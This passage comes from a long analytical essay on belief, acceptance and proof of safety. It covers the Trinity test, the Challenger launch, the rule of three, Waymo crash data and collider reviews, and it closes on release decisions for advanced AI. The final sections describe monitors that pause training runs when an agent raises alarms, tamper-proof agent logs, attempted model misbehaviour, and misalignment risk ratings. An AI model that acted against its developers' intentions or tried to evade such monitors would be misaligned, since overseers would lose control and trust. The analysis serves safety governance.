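The atmosphere did not ignite, but the explosion spread fallout (radioactive debris) over ranches and towns in New Mexico. The army had foreseen this danger and had sent out teams to measure radiation. It also had soldiers ready to evacuate people, but it did not warn or evacuate any residents. It told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. Many families went on collecting rainwater from their roofs and drinking milk from their own animals. Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2020, with great uncertainty, that the fallout had caused perhaps several hundred cancers, mainly of the thyroid. As with Hansson's chemical B, nobody can say for certain which patients would have been healthy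 without the fallout.

In 1990 Congress created a compensation scheme for people who had lived in parts of Nevada, Utah and Arizona downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests. It left out people downwind of the earlier Trinity test in New Mexico. Congress extended the scheme to New Mexico in July 2025, 80 years after Trinity. Eligible residents who developed one of the listed cancers can receive $100,000 without having to prove that fallout caused it. This avoids the problem of identifying victims, but the extension came too late for most people who were adults in 1945.

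The physicists could therefore be right that the bomb was safe in the sense they had studied and still have no grounds for calling it safe for the people nearby. LA-602 distinguishes the two, warning that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically. Someone who heard only that the scientists had ruled out a disaster could easily have missed the difference.

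The test also shows that official authorisation can give the people affected little say. The President's administration had approved the project and Congress had funded it, though few members knew what the money was for. The ranchers could not use either institution to question a test they had never heard of. A defender can reply that the country was at war and that asking the ranchers would have revealed the secret. That is a serious reason for not holding a public vote before the test, but a weaker one for giving no warning at all, and it does not explain why Congress left New Mexico out in 1990.

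If the scientists at Trinity had been certain, with good reason, that the explosion could not hurt anyone, there would have been no risk to authorise. Even without certainty, greater confidence can make a risk so small that asking permission is pointless, as it is for making toast. But the confidence has to cover every serious harm, and at Trinity the people who decided which harms to study were the ones who wanted to go ahead. Even a perfect proof that the explosion would not set the air on fire would not have given the ranchers a say over the fallout or helped them find out about it. Someone who had to get their agreement might have learned that they drank rainwater collected from their roofs, where fallout could land.

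## Whether decision-makers keep belief, acceptance and action apart

The physicists who checked whether the Trinity bomb would ignite the atmosphere were also working to make it explode. Philosophers disagree about how far to trust such people's checks. Cohen and Bratman's theory requires that people can reason from a premise without coming to believe it. Clifford doubted that people who strongly hold a belief, or want to hold it, can investigate it fairly. Both claims are about psychology, and a firm relies on one or the other whenever it decides who should test its system and who should plan the release.

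### Holding back a belief

Soter, in *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, tries to explain what happens in the mind of someone who accepts a proposition she does not believe. A belief normally guides a person's reasoning, attention and actions without effort. To accept something else, she has to notice where the belief is having an effect, block that effect and redirect her thinking. Soter calls this the gating view. Suppose a friend who is usually late promises to be on time for lunch. You can accept that he will be punctual by arriving a little early, making no other plans and not dwelling on the times he kept you waiting. It is harder for a parent who believes his child is lying about something serious to accept her word, because that belief can affect almost everything he thinks about her.

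Someone who has blocked a belief can leave the question open or assume the opposite. An engineer who believes her system is safe might treat its safety as undecided in a design review and then assume it has a defect when she plans a recall.

On this view, acceptance takes repeated effort, and some people are better at it than others. When they are distracted or busy, they are likely to fall back on what they believe. An overworked engineer who believes the system is safe, but has resolved not to rely on that belief, will start relying on it again. An overworked manager who has agreed to treat the system as safe despite his doubts may start to worry again, and his worry could be useful.

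Soter's evidence comes from research on how people regulate their emotions. People can sometimes prevent an emotion, for example by avoiding a situation or reinterpreting it. They can also hold back its effects once they feel it, as when someone keeps a straight face after seeing something disgusting. The studies Soter cites indicate that this second strategy, called response modulation, takes effort and makes people worse at other demanding tasks. It also doesn't directly stop the emotion from arising. Soter proposes that acceptance applies the same mechanisms to beliefs.

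This support is indirect, because the people in those studies were regulating emotions, not beliefs. Soter acknowledges that the research has paid less attention to how people suppress emotion's effects on reasoning, the effects that matter most for acceptance. She adds that suppression may be a particularly poor way to control these effects. Someone who can hide her disgust at a friend's cooking may still be unable to ignore it when deciding whether he should cater a wedding. The research makes it plausible that people can hold back a belief, but it does not show that they can do so well enough for a safety review.

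Soter also concedes that people who accept something for a long time may end up believing it, because accepting it changes what evidence they look for and how they evaluate it. If a firm spends two years planning on the premise that its system is safe, its engineers may run fewer of the tests that could show it is unsafe. Their belief in its safety would then fit the evidence they had collected, but the premise would have influenced what they collected.

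### People assigned a side

Experiments on people who have to take a side are closer to the firm's situation. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students and gave them all the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who had read the same material had awarded, and earned a reward if the guess was close. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement.

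In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than defendants, although the judge had awarded only $30,560. Nine of these pairs failed to settle. The students in the other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap between their guesses was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle.

In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias made no difference (Babcock and colleagues). Participants expected it in their opponents but seemed to think that they were immune themselves. People who learned which side they were on only after reading the case did not show the bias, which suggests that having a side affects how people read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

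In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated an experiment in this series, from *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), and described their results as largely in line with the original.

These students were playing litigants, who, unlike Cohen's lawyer, want to win for their own sake. *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012) examined participants in moot court competitions (mock appeals) at four American law schools over two years. After the competitions, the moot court students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. Their writing instructors tended to rate the overconfident students as worse advocates, so believing in the case does not seem to have helped them argue it.

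Those students had typically spent more than 30 hours on the case. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found a similar bias within 40 minutes. He divided law students into groups of three for a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. In each group, one student represented the government, one represented the defendant and one acted as a justice. Afterwards, 391 of them predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. Half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, as did 40% of the justices and 20% of the defendant's lawyers.

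Before some students made their predictions, Spamann also reminded them that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among these students and 31 points among students who learned their roles in class and received no reminder. He concludes that the reminder made no meaningful difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point gap runs from about 0 to 52 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction.

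Spamann points out that a gap of 30 points is also consistent with 70% of the students being unbiased. Some people may therefore be able to argue from a premise without coming to believe it, as Cohen's lawyer does, but a firm would find it hard to tell which of its staff can do this.

In experiments that Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman reported in 2010, participants played auditors advising either the buyer or the seller of a company. They gave their client a valuation and also made a private estimate, which earned a reward if it was accurate. The private estimates also leaned towards the client's side, and the researchers concluded that the participants believed their biased valuations. If participants had merely accepted the client's position for professional purposes, their private estimates should not have favoured the client.

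None of these experiments isolates the effect of acceptance, because people who take a side also want it to win, and most of these participants had to argue or negotiate for theirs. The builder who budgets £20,000 for her house doesn't want it to cost that much, so she may find it easier to keep her premise separate from her belief. Managers who want to release a system on Friday are more like the participants who argued for a side, since they also want a particular outcome.

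The results are mixed for Clifford as well. The bargainers who listed their weaknesses could evidently think of points against their own case when asked, and they showed no systematic bias afterwards. This is evidence against the strongest reading of his claim, that a partisan cannot examine a question fairly. But these students had only just been given their side, and the weaknesses were in the material in front of them. Clifford's shipowner had been trying to convince himself that his ship was safe, and he would have had to inspect it to find the rotten timber.

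### What an organisation accepts

An organisation may be able to separate acceptance from belief even if its members find this difficult. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. No member has to believe it personally. In one of her examples, people discussing a poem settle on an interpretation that may not be anyone's own. A member who later contradicts the group's view can expect a rebuke, unless she makes clear that she is speaking only for herself.

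Raimo Tuomela adapted this idea to organisations with a hierarchy. In his account, the members with authority to decide, whom he calls operative members, settle the group's view by accepting it together. The other members are expected to go along with it in their official roles. Raul Hakli argued in 2006 that the result is acceptance rather than belief, because a group can choose its view for practical reasons. Gilbert replied to such critics that a group's belief need not have every feature of an individual's.

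Jennifer Lackey objects to counting such decisions as a group's beliefs. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company jointly agree, for profit, to treat smoking as harmless. If that made it the company's belief, the company would not be lying when it told the public that smoking was harmless. Calling the decision an acceptance avoids this result, but the company could still mislead the public. Someone who hears "our position is that the product is safe" may reasonably assume that the company's experts think so.

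### The decision to launch Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, discussed the next day's launch of Challenger with NASA by telephone. The engineers feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to seal the boosters' joints properly. Thiokol recommended not launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous flight. The forecast was for temperatures below freezing.

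NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Hot gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest flight, but also on one at 75°F, so the link with temperature was not obvious. Thiokol's team asked for a break to talk privately. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, continued to argue against launching. Four managers, including Lund, decided without them to recommend the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

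Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, that the burden of proof had been reversed. Contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that evening they had to prove that it was unsafe. Lund similarly said that he and his colleagues had found themselves trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome can depend on who has to prove what. A manager who is 90% confident that the seals will hold cannot prove that they will hold or that they will fail. He will cancel the launch if the rule requires proof of safety to fly, and approve it if the rule requires proof of danger to cancel. His belief is the same under both rules, but the second makes safety a premise he uses until someone refutes it.

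When Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, he invited Lund to let what he accepted vary with the context, as Bratman allows. The record does not show whether Lund's beliefs changed along with his recommendation. If they did, his case supports those who doubt that people can keep belief and acceptance apart. If he still believed the launch was unsafe, he kept the two apart, but this did not protect the crew.

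The case is not clear evidence for Clifford either, because it shows that a fear of overlooking danger does not guarantee a good analysis. The commission criticised the managers for looking for a link with temperature only among the flights that had damaged seals. When it included the undamaged flights, the pattern was much clearer. Seals had been damaged on all four flights below 66°F, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers who opposed the launch had the strongest reason to make this comparison, but they did not present it that night.

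Thiokol's recommendation to launch fits Hakli's description of group acceptance, because the company's operative members adopted a premise that its experts on the seals still rejected. According to the commission, the senior NASA officials who gave final approval did not know that Thiokol had at first advised against the launch, or that its engineers still objected. They knew only what the company had accepted, and could easily have mistaken this for what its engineers believed.

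The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found the same division over the general risk of flying. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 300, while NASA management claimed it was 1 in 100,000.

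The shuttle's record did little to support the managers. There had been 24 flights before Challenger's last, all of which had returned safely. If the risk was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of this was

0.99^24 ≈ 79%,

so 24 safe returns were only slightly less likely on the engineers' figure than on the managers'. Feynman compared relying on past successes to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

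Feynman suggested two possible reasons for the managers' figure but did not claim to know which was true. The managers might have used it to reassure the government and secure funding. In that case, they adopted the figure for official purposes without believing it, and someone needed to make them disclose the engineers' estimates. Or they might have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In that case, they were mistaken and needed to talk to the engineers.

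The commission reported that the crew's weather briefing on the morning of the launch covered the temperature and the ice on the launch pad. But no one told them, then or earlier, of any concern about what low temperatures might do to the shuttle. Although they had volunteered for a dangerous flight, they had not given informed consent to the risk from cold seals. Feynman thought that astronauts, like test pilots, should know their risks. He also objected that NASA was encouraging ordinary citizens to fly as though the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. One of the seven crew members, Christa McAuliffe, was a schoolteacher.

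### Observations that could settle the dispute

Participants in the earlier experiments had to take a side. Researchers could remove that requirement to test whether planning on a premise is enough to change what people believe. They could give engineers a file on a system, ask how confident they were that it was safe, and then have half of them plan its release on the premise that it was safe. The planners would have nothing to gain from the release. All the engineers would then state their confidence again, with a reward for accuracy. If the planners had become more confident than the others, reasoning from the premise would by itself have changed their beliefs.

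Clifford's claim needs a different test. Researchers could show inspectors either an encouraging or a worrying history of some equipment, chosen at random, and count how many planted faults each group finds in the same time. The random choice matters because, in ordinary work, confident inspectors may be right, and find few faults because the equipment has few.

Each combination of results would favour a different division of work:

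| Does planning on safety increase belief in it? | Do convinced inspectors miss more faults? | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The same team can inspect and plan, if it writes down its premises |
| Yes | No | The same team can do both, if it records its confidence before planning begins |
| No | Yes | Planners can assess the evidence, but people who are not already convinced should inspect |
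| Yes | Yes | People who take no part in planning should inspect and assess, and report directly to whoever authorises the release |

The size of each effect would matter too, because outsiders cost money and usually know the system less well than the people who built it. If listing weaknesses worked as well for engineers as it did for the bargainers, a firm might not need outsiders. Otherwise, the firm would have to consider who paid the outsiders, since the people who played auditors favoured their clients even in private.

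Organisations could also collect evidence from their own decisions. Before each release, they could ask their experts privately how likely a serious failure was, and later compare the answers with the official premise and with what happened. If the experts' estimates drifted towards the official premise without new evidence, that would suggest acceptance was affecting belief. Whoever authorises a release should see the estimates beforehand. At NASA, senior officials would then have heard from Boisjoly and Thompson as well as from the four managers.

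## How small a risk the evidence can establish

After 24 safe flights, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. Even an unbiased manager could not have established such a low risk from 24 flights. This kind of limit matters on every view of when people may deploy something dangerous. Jeffrey's physician needs a probability to weigh against the stakes, Smith's developer needs evidence that would make a death surprising, and a firm that asks for consent has to tell people how large the risk is.

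### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a record with no failures would be surprising, and statisticians conventionally draw the line at a 5% chance. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open is therefore the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

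Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

***p* ≈ 3/*n***.

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It applies to flights, vaccine doses and AI model tests. For the shuttle it gives 3/24, or 1 in 8. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure with flight data alone.

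Medical researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3/1,250, or 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

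The 95% means that if the risk were higher than 3/*n*, a record this good would turn up less than 5% of the time. It is not a credence that the risk is below 3/*n*. To get one, we also have to say how likely different failure rates seemed before the trial. The firm's trial with 3,000 volunteers could cut the remaining risk to about 1 in 20 million only because we assumed that any defect would kill 1 in 1,000 users and was unlikely to begin with. Without those assumptions, the trial shows only, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. To establish a risk of 1 in a million by trial alone, the firm would need 3 million volunteers, three times as many people as it wants to serve. Nearly all of its confidence must come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of how the system works.

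### Miles without a death

In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If we treat each mile as a trial, the distance that a fleet must drive without killing anyone, to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, is

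3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles requires about 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Safer cars are harder to assess because researchers have fewer crashes to count.

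The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same throughout, as Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out. Developers of self-driving cars revise their software often, and after each revision it is unclear how much of the old record still counts.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Much of the published evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* also reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

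Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, while average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. An outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, though in Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

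Driverless taxis often travel empty, which may explain some of the difference in injuries. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the outcomes of crashes, not their frequency, and found that empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between automated and human-driven vehicles. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the improvement.

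Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in three of its five areas. The rule of three shows how much each of these records can establish:

| | Miles driven | Highest rate the record leaves open (per million miles) | Human rate (per million miles) | Chance that average human drivers would match the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | Less than 0.01% |
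| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | About 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | About 15% |

In Los Angeles, the cars are almost certainly better than average drivers at avoiding serious injuries. In Austin they probably are, but the margin is narrow. In Atlanta the record is just as clean but far too short to show that they are better.

Nobody can yet say the same about deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo groups fatal crashes with serious injuries. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths. Its comparisons also exclude freeways, come from cities with little snow and combine many versions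 of the software. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo now reports, a single version would have to run unchanged for about 69 weeks, without a death, to reach 275 million.

Before each release, Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo does not claim that these comparisons show its cars to be safe enough, but the crash data provide a check on its judgement after the cars are already driving among the public.

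### The cost of waiting for proof

People also die while regulators wait for better evidence. Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average American driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the earlier release saved more lives over 30 years under every set of conditions they modelled, possibly hundreds of thousands more. One reason to expect this is that cars may improve faster once they are in use, as RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) mentions. The same article warns that crashes caused by immature technology could provoke a public backlash that stops the industry altogether.

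By Kalra and Paddock's method, it would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show that cars with a death rate 10% below the human rate are safer than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars would need about a thousand years to drive that far, although Americans together do it in three days. A regulator who wants to release cars once they are 10% safer therefore cannot use deaths in test driving to confirm beforehand that they are. She could use injury crashes, which are far more common, but she would have to assume that whatever prevents injuries prevents deaths to a similar degree. If she is wrong, she may release cars that are slightly more dangerous than human drivers. Kalra and Groves have shown that taking this risk can be reasonable, but not that the cars meet the standard.

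### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Some harms are too large for anyone to test by trial and error. People then have to rely on a calculation, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers often misunderstand what such a calculation tells them. If experts calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion, this is the chance given that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the argument's being sound and ¬A its being flawed. The total probability is

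**P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)**,

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about 1 in a million. This is a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If the experts refined their calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

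A flaw can lie in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the arithmetic. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but their model had left out a contribution from lithium-7, and the test yielded 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing about radioactive heating, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the omission. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Since many flawed papers escape retraction, they regard 1 in 1,000 as an optimistic estimate of the share that are flawed.

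Ord and colleagues argue that when experts calculate a risk of 1 in a billion, the main concern about a flaw is that they may have underestimated the danger, because the true figure could be much higher but only very slightly lower. They say their argument wouldn't prohibit acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Their argument also allows that very small probabilities can be justified. People can run lotteries on probabilities below 1 in a million because they understand how the draw works.

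The weak point in the formula is P(X | ¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument for safety is flawed. A flaw in that argument is not in itself a reason to expect catastrophe. If this probability were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that this term is the hardest to estimate, and their formula shows which numbers someone would have to defend without supplying their values.

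The correction matters less when the calculated risk is higher, unless flaws are fairly likely. The firm puts the chance of a lethal defect at 0.001. With the same two 1 in 1,000 chances, the total barely moves. But if there is a 1% chance that the firm's analysis is flawed, and a 10% chance of a defect in that case, the total is

(0.001 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.002,

which is about the break-even point for a system that saves two lives.

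### The collider reviews

Ord and colleagues apply their argument to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN. Before it opened, some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the grounds for dismissing the black hole danger changed. In 2003 a group of physicists relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Five years later, their successors relied mainly on evidence from cosmic rays and declared that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger".

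*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (LHC Safety Assessment Group, 2008) explains that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, some of them with more energy than the LHC can produce. These bodies are still there, so such collisions cannot be dangerous. The collisions amount to an enormous number of trials without a failure, which makes 3/*n* tiny. This argument answers much of the worry about flawed arguments, because it does not depend on an untested theory of black holes.

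But the trials have to resemble what the collider does. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one from the LHC's head-on collisions might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano, whose 2008 analysis Ord and colleagues describe, addressed this with three arguments. First, several physical theories imply that the black holes would decay. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would then stop the ones made by cosmic rays, so its survival would be evidence of safety. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance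 that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. They are not fully independent, because the same physicists built them using overlapping theories, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

An earlier review shows why some doubt should remain. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists used cosmic rays to calculate that the risk from strange matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if planets were often destroyed, people could only observe that their own had survived. Experts had missed this flaw in an important safety argument, though it had not hidden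 any danger. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected calculation put the risk from accelerators even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues then ask what the LHC would have to satisfy. Suppose we would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of destroying the Earth must be below

1,000/6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

If the chance of a serious flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that the cosmic-ray evidence provides that argument, since most of the flaws anyone could find in the theory of black holes would not change the fact that the stars have survived. An exact figure is much harder to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that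 physicists have published no odds of a black-hole disaster, but that Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^−40. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 10^−36, and nobody has evidence about their own mistakes that could support such a number.

### Certifying what nobody can show

A physicist may still be justified in believing that the LHC will not destroy the Earth. On Smith's account of justification, for example, she needs only evidence that would make a disaster abnormal, and she has plenty. But it does not follow that she is justified in believing the probability is below 1 in a billion. For that, she would also need grounds for thinking a disastrous flaw in her reasoning is at least that unlikely.

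Suppose the law permits an experiment only if the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in a billion, and an official certifies that it is. If no trial or argument could establish a risk that low, she is accepting the claim in Cohen's sense, which means she adopts a policy of treating the requirement as met. If she also believes the claim, her belief goes beyond her evidence. She may well be right about the risk, and she may have good reasons to go ahead, such as the lives a vaccine would save. But these reasons are practical, and a certificate that presents the figure as a finding hides them from the people exposed to the risk, who might have wanted to dispute them.

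## Release decisions for advanced AI

Like the official who signs the certificate, a company that releases an advanced AI model has to declare the risk low enough, often without evidence that could put a number on it, and much of that risk falls on people outside the company. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published detailed accounts of how they decide. In some statements the companies express a probability, while in others they only state a premise they have chosen to work with.

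### Safety cases

A safety case divides a main claim, for example that a model will not cause a serious accident in a hospital, into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the whole argument should show that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy". "Acceptably" combines a factual claim about the size of the risk with a judgement that people should tolerate it. An early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), likewise uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

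Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who study how engineers justify confidence in critical systems, want the justification for the factual claim to be indefeasible. This means, roughly, that the people making the argument have searched so thoroughly for objections that no credible new information would change the conclusion. They must check that the argument is logically sound, record each objection and their answer to it, and list the doubts they could not resolve. Someone must then consciously decide whether to tolerate those doubts.

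A high credence is not enough by itself, because a single test could overturn a credence that rests only on the record of similar systems. Proceeding despite unresolved doubts, without believing that they are unfounded, calls for acceptance in Cohen's sense.

Developers of advanced AI do not claim to meet such a standard. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they are hard to construct as rigorously as in aviation because each level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, so they do not cover deployment.

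The guidelines therefore set out working rules, such as keeping tamper-proof records of what AI agents do and automatically pausing a run when a monitor raises a serious alarm. They do not express a belief that the models are safe or a probability that they are. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the model is not well behaved, even if it is also evidence that the safeguards work.

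By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. Judging how close the arguments in these safety cases come to Bloomfield and Rushby's standard requires reading them.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. A system card is a document in which a developer describes its tests of a model, and the summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model contains several kinds of claim:

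| Subject | Anthropic's statement | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | It treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known weapons, but not novel ones | Working premises, with supporting evidence |
| Misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | Estimate of risk, in words |
| AI research | Its measures do not show that AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development | Measurement |
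| Cyberattacks | It sees no indication that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities | Report of an unsuccessful search |
| Jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) | It has chosen a temporarily wider safety margin | Decision |

Anthropic uses the language of acceptance when it discusses weapons. It treats the model as having the lesser capability as a precaution, and therefore keeps extra biological safeguards in place. If this premise is wrong, the safeguards will needlessly obstruct some legitimate research. The premise that the model lacks the greater capability is less cautious and needs stronger evidence, because a mistake could help someone make a new kind of weapon. Anthropic supports it by comparing the model with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, so the premise is only as reliable as the assessment of Mythos. The newer model differed only modestly from Mythos and still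 had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos below the threshold.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, noticed the same reasoning about another recent model and thought it made sense. But he complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, which means that models score too highly for the tests to tell them apart, and that the company was relying on impressions instead.

The statement about misalignment is more like a credence, because it changed with the evidence. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed the alignment risk of its most capable general-access model as very low. By September the rating was "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It still released new models that month. The rating does not show how much worse it would have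 to become before Anthropic withheld a model.

The argument behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely". Another is that, if it exists, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Without a numerical scale, readers may understand these words very differently. Suppose they agree that "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 50, the chance that such misalignment exists and goes on to cause a catastrophe is at most

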